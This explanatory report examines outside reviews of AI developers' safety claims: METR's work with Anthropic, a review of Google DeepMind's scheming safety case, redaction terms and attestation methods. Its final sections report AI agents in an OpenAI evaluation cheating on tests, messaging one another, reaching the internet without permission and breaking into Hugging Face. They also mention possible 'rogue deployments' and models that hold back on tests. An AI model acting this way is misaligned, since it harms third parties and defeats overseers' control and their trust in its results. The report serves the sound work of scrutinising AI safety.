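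Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. These conclusions rested partly on internal evidence that Anthropic did not let them publish. AP (2026) opened its report by saying that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before, but left the range out of that opening.

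In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The evaluators treated this as very loose evidence, but it does not have to conflict with a figure of two for the overall pace of progress. In Cotra's rough model, progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power, so to double the overall pace, methods would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. As the easiest ideas are used up, they would have to work faster still, and Cotra's final estimate is about 10 times.

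Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, personally thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Days before METR published, Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

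According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so they were probably not looking for data to confirm a view they already held. Readers can check this point in favour of METR's estimate without seeing the evidence behind it.

### Google DeepMind's safety case

The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's work had almost none of METR's access. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that the company published in 2025 about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claimed that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The argument ran as follows:

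1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.
3. The model therefore could not cause severe harm by scheming.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on the Google DeepMind review. That is roughly four person-months in total, compared with about six for METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. Google DeepMind clarified what it meant by its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft.

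The reviewers used a method called Assurance 2.0, which breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns. Together they then searched every step for "defeaters", specific reasons it might fail, and developed the most promising ones into counter-arguments. They also tried formally weighing how strongly each test result supported each claim. Although the paper recommends a review method, it reports that two of the reviewers found this weighing valuable as a discipline but did not find its outputs directly useful.

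The reviewers praised Google DeepMind's safety case for setting out its argument and some of its weak points more openly than most public justifications do. Their most serious objection was to the first premise. Google DeepMind had supported it partly with the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy.

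The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which software caused large losses without any need for stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a bad software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

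The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted a definition that included losses above $1 billion, and Knight lost less than half that. Google DeepMind could also reply that both cases were accidents, while its argument concerns deliberate harm by a model. But the CrowdStrike case counts against the premise. If one faulty change can get past ordinary checks by accident and do that much damage, a deliberately harmful change might not need exceptional stealth.

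The reviewers also found the scope of the safety case unclear. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a small research group or by a company of about 185,000 people that runs Search, Android and Chrome. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory around it, or whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment. Google DeepMind also did not explain what future behaviour would invalidate the case, which assumed that Gemini lacked certain abilities. The company wants to improve some of those abilities because they make a product more useful.

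Google DeepMind might have been able to answer several of these points quickly. METR removed or downgraded some of its objections to Anthropic's reports after private correspondence, but the reviewers of Google DeepMind had no comparable exchange. Their objections therefore remain open, and a reader cannot tell which ones stem from flaws in the company's safety work and which only from gaps in what it published.

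### What a developer should hand over

The reviewers turned these gaps into recommendations for what a developer should supply with a safety case. Most come from industries such as aviation and car manufacturing, where reviewers expect to receive them:

- **A criticality class.** The developer rates how severe a failure could be, how exposed people are to it, and how well anyone could control it. The class determines how rigorous the rest of the work must be. Google DeepMind supplied no such analysis, so the reviewers made their own and arrived at high criticality.
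- **A verification plan.** This sets out how the developer will check that the system meets each safety requirement, so that a reviewer can compare the checks with the plan.
- **Risk pathways.** The developer lists the routes by which the system could cause severe harm. Reviewers should draw up their own list before comparing the two, because a list they have already read will shape what they think of.
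- **A justified acceptance of the remaining risk.** Some risk always remains, and the developer should explain why it is tolerable.
- **Access for reviewers.** They need the supporting documents, a description of the system and its surroundings, and people who can answer questions.

The reviewers' list of pathways included some that don't involve scheming. A company might rely on AI so heavily that its human checks weaken, or an unreliable model might cause severe harm by mistake. A safety case about scheming could be sound without covering these pathways, so a regulator would need to know which other documents cover them.

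### Few cases, mostly from one company

| Review | What the developer claimed | What the reviewers saw | Their verdict | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Very low sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, checklist answers, interviews | Agreed; some reasoning overconfident | Significant issues fell from 6 to 3 and minor ones from 17 to 9 |
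| METR, March 2026 | Very low sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers | Agreed; unsure that tests would reveal hidden goals | Revised report |
| METR, May 2026 | Very low risk from automated research | Survey questions, some monitoring results, written answers | Agreed; evidence inadequate | Corrections to the account of the survey |
| METR, November 2026 | Research not yet twice as fast | Private report, internal data, interviews | Risk low; threshold plausibly crossed | None known |
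| Google DeepMind's reviewers, April 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro unable to cause severe harm by scheming | Published documents, one clarification | Main premise not established | None known |

These reviews provide little evidence about AI developers in general, because Anthropic chose to write risk reports and to let METR examine them. A company with a worse argument would have less reason to do either. There are a few cases at other companies, such as METR's review of OpenAI's methodology for the gpt-oss models, which is linked in METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Even at Anthropic, outside review has depended largely on the company's initiative. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

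METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all four of its reviews in the table. If the risks were low, both a strict reviewer and a lenient one would have agreed, so the agreement alone does not show which kind METR is. The details of the reviews are better evidence, because a lenient reviewer would not have written that it would probably have rejected a conclusion on the company's evidence, or pointed out that a public sentence was more confident than the private one behind it.

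A second reviewer might still reject reasoning that the first accepted. In March METR agreed that showing low risk on each of Anthropic's eight routes to harm was enough to show low risk overall. Mowshowitz, a writer with no special access, rejected a similar claim in the August report on the grounds that preparing for eight dangers does not show that a company is ready for one it did not think of. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case also questioned whether its list of dangers was complete.

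A reviewer who responds to a company's report also tends to stay within the questions the company chose. METR avoided this in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by writing its own assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Assessing all four companies on the same question makes them easier to compare.

These cases do show that access to unpublished material can change what a reviewer finds. Correspondence revealed the missing survey answer, and the "factor of 2" discrepancy came to light because METR could read both versions of the report. The Google DeepMind team spent months on an unusually clear public document and found serious problems with its logic, but could not have discovered either kind of error.

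## Access, redaction and independence when the evidence is confidential

An evaluator who reads a developer's private records usually cannot publish them. Readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer, which helps only if the evaluator saw enough and had no reason to be lenient.

### Evidence that is also a trade secret

Claude Mythos Preview's large lead over earlier models raised the question of whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic interviewed the human researchers it credited with the gains and concluded that they had made their advances without significant help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company calling this finding its most direct evidence and also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly".

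Proving that people had made the discovery would have required Anthropic to explain it, which would have let competitors copy it. The problem is worse for evidence about weapons, because the most convincing proof that a model can help someone build a weapon is a transcript of it doing so.

A document can also depend on confidential evidence without containing any redactions, so readers who look only for redactions would not notice that evidence was left out. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research had no specific redactions that the company asked METR to comment on. But it relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and the staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

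### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluation puts an outside team inside the company, with access close to that of its own staff. METR's eleven-week assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic, which ended on 29 October 2026, came fairly close to this. The team interviewed staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which developers meter model use), which METR used mostly for data analysis.

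Brinsa writes that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. For this assessment, METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. It had tested one of them, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, in a separate evaluation.

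Evaluators who have to request each file can only ask for files they know exist. On 15 October, two weeks before the work ended, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six people, who have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). People who can use a company's internal tools can look for things that nobody offered them. They still could not rule out a careful deception, which the highest AI Assurance Level would require them to do.

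Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work, so she has an interest in the question, but she is right. If six people see everything but use methods that nobody else can repeat, readers have to rely on those six people's informed opinions.

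### Reading a redaction statement

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but it told readers that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Readers know this because METR had negotiated the right to publish a redaction statement, in which the evaluator discloses whether the company removed anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. METR also printed a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and notes in the text describe every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions.

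The table lets readers give less weight to conclusions that depend on hidden evidence. But METR acknowledged that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the confidential information. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to conclude from it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's scientific judgement as well as its honesty. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers were relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

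Other redactions have been milder. When someone asked about METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, who works at METR, listed the cuts on a web forum. They were details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He wrote that none of them affected the conclusions. A list like this takes almost no effort and lets outsiders judge whether the cuts look harmless.

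METR used a checklist in its 2025 sabotage review but was unable to publish Anthropic's answers. Readers know that the company gave certain assurances but not exactly what they were, so an employee who knew that one was false might never find out that the company had given it.

Anthropic has also used an AI model to check its redactions. It gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft of the August risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web, and opened with a disclosure that a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's own assessment. No human team could read that much material so quickly, and an AI reviewer can work without confidential material leaving the company. But Anthropic chose the model, trained it and wrote its instructions. The check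 would be more credible if an outside evaluator chose the model and the questions.

### What four companies agreed to

METR had tried different terms earlier in the year in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which confidential facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report on all four.

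The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

METR was also unusually frank about the pilot's weaknesses. Any company could have left without public notice any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether anyone besides the four participants named in the public report started and then left. Companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that this judgement was subjective and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. If the pilot's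 redaction statement lists no redactions, material that METR considered unimportant may therefore still be missing.

METR also wrote that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation", which seems fair.

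The companies allowed METR to publish the uncomfortable conclusion that their internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR added that the agents could not have made such deployments highly robust. A company with full control over the text would probably not have included the first conclusion.

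### Editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the private negotiations.

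The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The measures they discussed included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Both would make leaks less likely, but staff may be less candid with an evaluator when a colleague is watching, and the ban would make it harder for one team to assess several companies at once, as METR did in its pilot.

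Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and sign off on reports from new firms as they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

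Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators makes some sense, because a new firm is more likely to misread what it sees. But a company could correct errors without a right to block the report, by sending the evaluator a list of them and publishing a reply if the evaluator disagreed. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, which states that laboratories already using it let review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent. If so, at least some developers have accepted much less control than Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking.

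Terms also differ from one piece of work to the next, even between the same evaluator and company. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review of its misalignment report. Anthropic made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions. Four days after publishing its assessment of research at Anthropic, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 on different terms. The text came from Anthropic's system card. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final version.

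| METR's work | What the company could do | What readers learned about changes |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Redact its own information or leave silently, but not approve the report | A note only where METR considered a cut highly relevant |
| Review of misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Assessment of research speed-up, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed, with a table of what METR could and could not discuss |
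| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Review and edit the text | METR signed off on the final version |

A buyer who reads that "METR evaluated the model" should find out which of these terms applied. Editorial independence also doesn't guarantee that readers see the full evidence. Anthropic could remove most of the important evidence from the November assessment and still keep Amodei's promise, because METR controlled its methods and conclusions. The promise protects readers from a softened verdict, but they would still need the evidence to check whether the verdict is correct.

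### Who chooses and pays

Anthropic says that evaluators need independence, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate, but it chooses its own evaluators. Besides METR, it works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture. In September it named Accenture's AI arm, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. The Next Web reported that Anthropic is paying the firm, and that Anthropic said in the September announcement that this is not how it should work.

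METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. It is funded by donors such as foundations and private individuals, and promises to disclose in each report any conflict of interest it could not remove. However, it uses significant amounts of free tokens from the companies. The tokens give the companies less influence than a fee would, because METR can't pay salaries with them, but METR also uses them for research and engineering and would have to replace them if a company stopped supplying them.

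Access is a bigger source of dependence. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations that METR did, twelve of them in partnership with developers. The other three, done with no company involvement, were all of DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, whose weights anyone can download. With a closed model, an evaluator can test only what the public can use unless the company grants more access.

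Companies can also refuse access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. If a company can turn away a government body, a nonprofit has little leverage when it objects to a redaction.

In the Gujarat trial, auditors became much more accurate when plants could neither choose nor pay them, though the reform also introduced back-checks. METR is not paid by the developers it evaluates, but they still choose it. A regulator could choose evaluators instead, but it would probably choose from the same small group. METR already advises the European AI Office under a paid contract and receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute. If METR misunderstands a danger, the officials who rely on its advice may misunderstand it too,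 although these ties do not make METR less independent of Anthropic.

People also move between companies and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI, according to Wikipedia's *METR*. Experience with frontier models gives evaluators a better idea of where the problems will be, but they may go easy on former colleagues or on a company they hope to join. There is little public evidence on how often people move in either direction, or whether it affects their findings. A waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had reviewed would reduce the risk, but it could also deter some of the few people able to do the work.

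### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

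Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what instructions they had. Both accounts could be partly true if someone whose job was to talk to evaluators also told them things the company had not cleared. A company has to be able to discipline staff who leak real secrets, or it would never let evaluators in.

Whoever is right, other employees who are unsure what counts as sensitive will probably say less to an evaluator, and the evaluator will not know what they left out. The staff protections in California's SB 53 may not help much, because they mainly cover reports to the authorities about serious dangers or breaches of the law, and METR is a private nonprofit, not an authority. Companies and evaluators could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing which employees may talk to the evaluator, what they may discuss, and whose permission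 they do not need. They could then publish those terms with the evaluator's report.

### Should the evidence simply be public?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and would be even if evaluators had better terms. Her argument concerns loss of control, the danger that people can no longer stop or correct AI systems, and she was writing in a personal capacity, not for METR. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. The companies' claims are also too general to prove or disprove cleanly.

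An auditor needs a definite claim and an agreed way of checking it. Cotra thinks loss-of-control risk has neither yet, so evaluators should act more like scientists, forming hypotheses, looking for evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers would have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but would rely as little as possible on the evaluators' judgement on difficult questions.

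She expects three benefits from this. Companies could learn from one another's safety work in enough detail to copy it, which competitors find hard to arrange privately. Outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company staff from moving faster, could help set standards. Readers could tell good evaluators from bad ones, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

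METR's November assessment supports much of her argument, which she had published six weeks earlier. The evaluators were checking a fairly definite claim, that research was not yet twice as fast, but their estimates still varied widely depending on their assumptions. If people who have seen the evidence disagree about what it means, a reader needs more than their conclusions.

Even the kind of report Cotra prefers has gaps. She cites METR's investigation of the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, which has an appendix on methods but omits the evaluators' prompts and code. She accepts that limited staff time and companies' intellectual property will always keep some evidence out of these reports.

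### The case for confidentiality

Public evidence reaches competitors as well as scientists. Cotra counts this as an advantage for safety methods, such as better ways of monitoring agents. But publishing evidence about how a company made its research faster could do serious harm, because rivals would learn to go faster too. Someone who believes that AI development is already moving dangerously fast has a good reason to keep that evidence private. Her argument for publication is strongest for information about safeguards, incidents and tests of alignment, and weakest for evidence about faster research, the subject of METR's November assessment.

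Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models in March and run up a substantial bill. In May, attackers, possibly the same ones, probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. These incidents might reasonably make a company hesitate to give METR details it would not want a rival or a hostile government to have.

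Without some confidentiality, developers might refuse access, since few laws oblige them to grant it. METR was able to read Anthropic's private report, and so learned that the company's private estimate was less certain than its public one. If every document METR read had to be made public, Anthropic would probably have shared less.

These arguments justify keeping some evidence from the public, but they do not show that only one outside group should see it. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted version of METR's report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the missing material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to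 verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that reasons for not publishing material do not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies put competition before public safety.

This request is a useful test of the company's reason. A parliamentary committee does not build AI models, so showing it the evidence would help a competitor only if the document leaked. That danger is real, and politicians may lack the expertise to interpret internal training data. Anthropic could reduce both problems by letting a technical adviser to the committee read the evidence in a secure room. If it refused even that, outsiders would have more reason to suspect that it was protecting its commercial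 position and not just slowing down its rivals. Both motives may well be present, and nobody can tell how much each mattered without reading what Anthropic removed.

Another solution would be to give a second evaluator the same access as METR. The second evaluator could read the confidential evidence and report only whether it reached the same conclusions. This would give the public a check on METR's judgement without revealing any secrets.

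### Proving a result without revealing the model

Technology could replace some of this trust. Trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs can show that someone ran a stated test on a stated model, without revealing the questions or the model's weights. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge proposed attestable audits, which use trusted hardware to do this. Anthropic has also worked on the problem, under the name FlashProve.

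The hardware method relies on a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. A test might go like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the program that will run the test, and both inspect it.
2. The machine loads the program into the sealed area and calculates a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer built in. Both sides can now confirm that the agreed program is running.
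4. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions. Neither can see what the other has sent.
5. The program runs the test and releases only the score, with fingerprints of the model and the questions and a signature that anyone can check.

This keeps the model from being copied by the auditor and hides the test questions from the developer, so the developer cannot train its model on them. Readers no longer have to take the auditor's word for the score, but they do have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the hardware. Researchers have broken several such systems, some by tampering with the machine itself, and in an audit the developer may well own the machine.

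A cryptographic proof removes the need for a special chip. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights, runs the test, and produces a mathematical proof that a model with that fingerprint earned the stated score. A "zero-knowledge" proof does this without revealing anything else about the weights. But producing the proof has usually taken far more computing than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for a large model and a long test.

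Either method could make a system card harder to fake. If a card reported that a model answered 31% of a set of virology questions correctly, a reader could confirm the figure without trusting the developer or the auditor. Several things would remain unproved:

- **Which model customers use.** A proof about one set of weights says nothing about a later version, or about the tools and instructions a supplier adds. A customer would need further proofs that its own requests go to the tested model.
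- **How many times the developer tried.** Suppose that a model's true average is 31% and the score typically varies by about 3 percentage points between runs. If the developer ran the test 20 times and published only the lowest result, that result would be about 25%, with a perfectly valid proof. The auditor would have to keep the questions secret or register every attempt.
- **Whether the model did its best.** A badly written prompt, or a model that held back because it recognised the test, would produce a genuine but misleading score.
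- **Evidence that is not a calculation.** METR relied partly on interviews, and no chip can certify that an employee gave a frank answer. A company could prove that it had calculated a trend correctly from a set of internal figures, but not that the figures were complete.

Above all, a proof of a test score cannot show that the test measures the risk. OpenAI's o3 and o1 got identical scores on the easier virology test. Even if OpenAI had supplied flawless proofs of those scores, a reader who checked them would have missed o3's improvement.

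## What happened after assessments were published

A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a "very low" risk rating was right. Even if a company's models had a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe each year, nine years in ten would pass without one. Later events are a better test of the smaller claims that support a rating, such as that the filters were on for everyone who needed them, or that staff would notice a model misbehaving. In 2026, several such claims turned out to be wrong or incomplete.

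### Whether companies act on findings

Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for signs that AI companies fix what outsiders find. Their study, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, came out of Harvard in November 2026. They collected 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 reports, which government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed these down:

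- 211 findings were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.
- 179 of the 211 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

More than four fifths of the findings dropped out at the first step. This is reasonable, because a developer has nothing to fix when a model is found to be no better at chemistry than its predecessor. Using the developers' own frameworks is also fair to them, since it judges them only on dangers they had said they cared about.

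A company's response counted only if it was a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. By these criteria, 154 of the 179 findings (86%) had no response.

The companies may still have acted. A company that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. It may have had a good reason, because describing a repair can alert attackers to other systems with the same weakness. Companies had also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026. If they had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57%, but the public record would still show 14%.

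The difference matters less to a buyer than it might seem, because a buyer who reads about a flaw needs to know whether the product still has it and can't learn that from an unannounced repair. The definition of a response is also strict. Anthropic's corrections to a document after METR's reviews would probably not count, because they didn't change a safeguard.

Governments did not do much better. The researchers documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. The weakness was in the follow-up, since nobody had to answer the published findings. The researchers compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying repairs. American transport law has a simple procedure for responses. When the National Transportation Safety Board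 sends the Secretary of Transportation a safety recommendation, the Secretary has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons for any refusal. A similar rule for AI would not force a company to agree with an evaluator, but outsiders would no longer have to guess at the company's response.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's February 2026 rating for chemical and biological weapons depended partly on who could use its models without the filters that block dangerous answers. Anthropic said it vetted these users manually. It listed up to 10,000 exemptions at a life sciences company, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others.

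In August, Anthropic disclosed that a much larger group had used its models without the filters. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. A setting meant for internal use had switched off logging along with the filters, so the company's usual reviews could not catch the problem.

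Anthropic now accepts that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The report described a check for a very similar fault, in which Anthropic regularly sent the same test prompts through its own service and two cloud providers to confirm that all three blocked the same content. That check could pass every time even though the contractors' platforms had no filter. Anthropic had earlier estimated that a highly effective, publicly known way around the filters would be available on no more than one day in five to ten, but the contractors needed no workaround for eleven months because their platforms were unfiltered.

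To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people tried to provoke bad answers, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

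This is fairly reassuring, but reading a random sample of 30 more exercises could not show what the model had missed. To find that out, staff would have had to sample transcripts the model had passed as harmless.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It still raised its February risk rating from very low to low, partly because the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". The main fault was that the February report's list of groups with access was incomplete, even if everything it said about the listed groups was right. An auditor who checked the list against records of all the company's traffic might have found the missing 50,000, but a reviewer working only from the report could not have.

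Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch a smaller incident on the same platforms. In February the company had named stolen access keys as a way around its filters and described its monitoring for leaks. In April 2026 it learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which they could use without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

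The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A reader therefore cannot conclude that Anthropic's were worse than average.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reported that the company's new models, Sol and Terra, could find software weaknesses but had been unable in tests to carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish on hardened targets. By 12 July, agents in one of OpenAI's security evaluations had broken into Hugging Face and gained high-level access to several of its clusters.

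These two facts do not quite contradict each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model, similar in scale to Sol, that the system card did not cover. Sol agents played a smaller part, copying some private data into a public dataset. Agents that should have worked separately had also found ways to share discoveries, and together they could do far more than one agent alone, which a test of single agents would not have measured. OpenAI could also dispute whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target.

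The card mostly described safeguards around the public product. OpenAI later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure in this kind of test more than a hundredfold. A card can therefore describe the public product accurately but give readers little idea of what the company's models might do in internal tests.

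OpenAI had warned of the underlying behaviour in the card, where it reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though absolute rates remained low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes the company calling Sol "overly persistent in pursuit of user goals".

METR (2026), an outside evaluator, had seen something similar. It reported on 26 June that it could not robustly measure Sol's capabilities because the model had cheated. After discarding the cheating attempts, METR estimated that Sol could handle tasks that take a person 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR was mainly testing the model's capabilities rather than its behavior, so the cheating counted largely as a measurement problem. Two weeks later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to their test.

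A low rate of misbehaviour is also less reassuring when a company runs a test many times. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of its security test runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, so at a rate of 12.6%, a single attempt at each would produce about 113 attempts to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of those tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Many agents were apparently stuck on problems that may have had no legitimate solution, and kept trying.

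The company also missed its own warnings. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July a security team blocked some of the agents' routes, still without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed.

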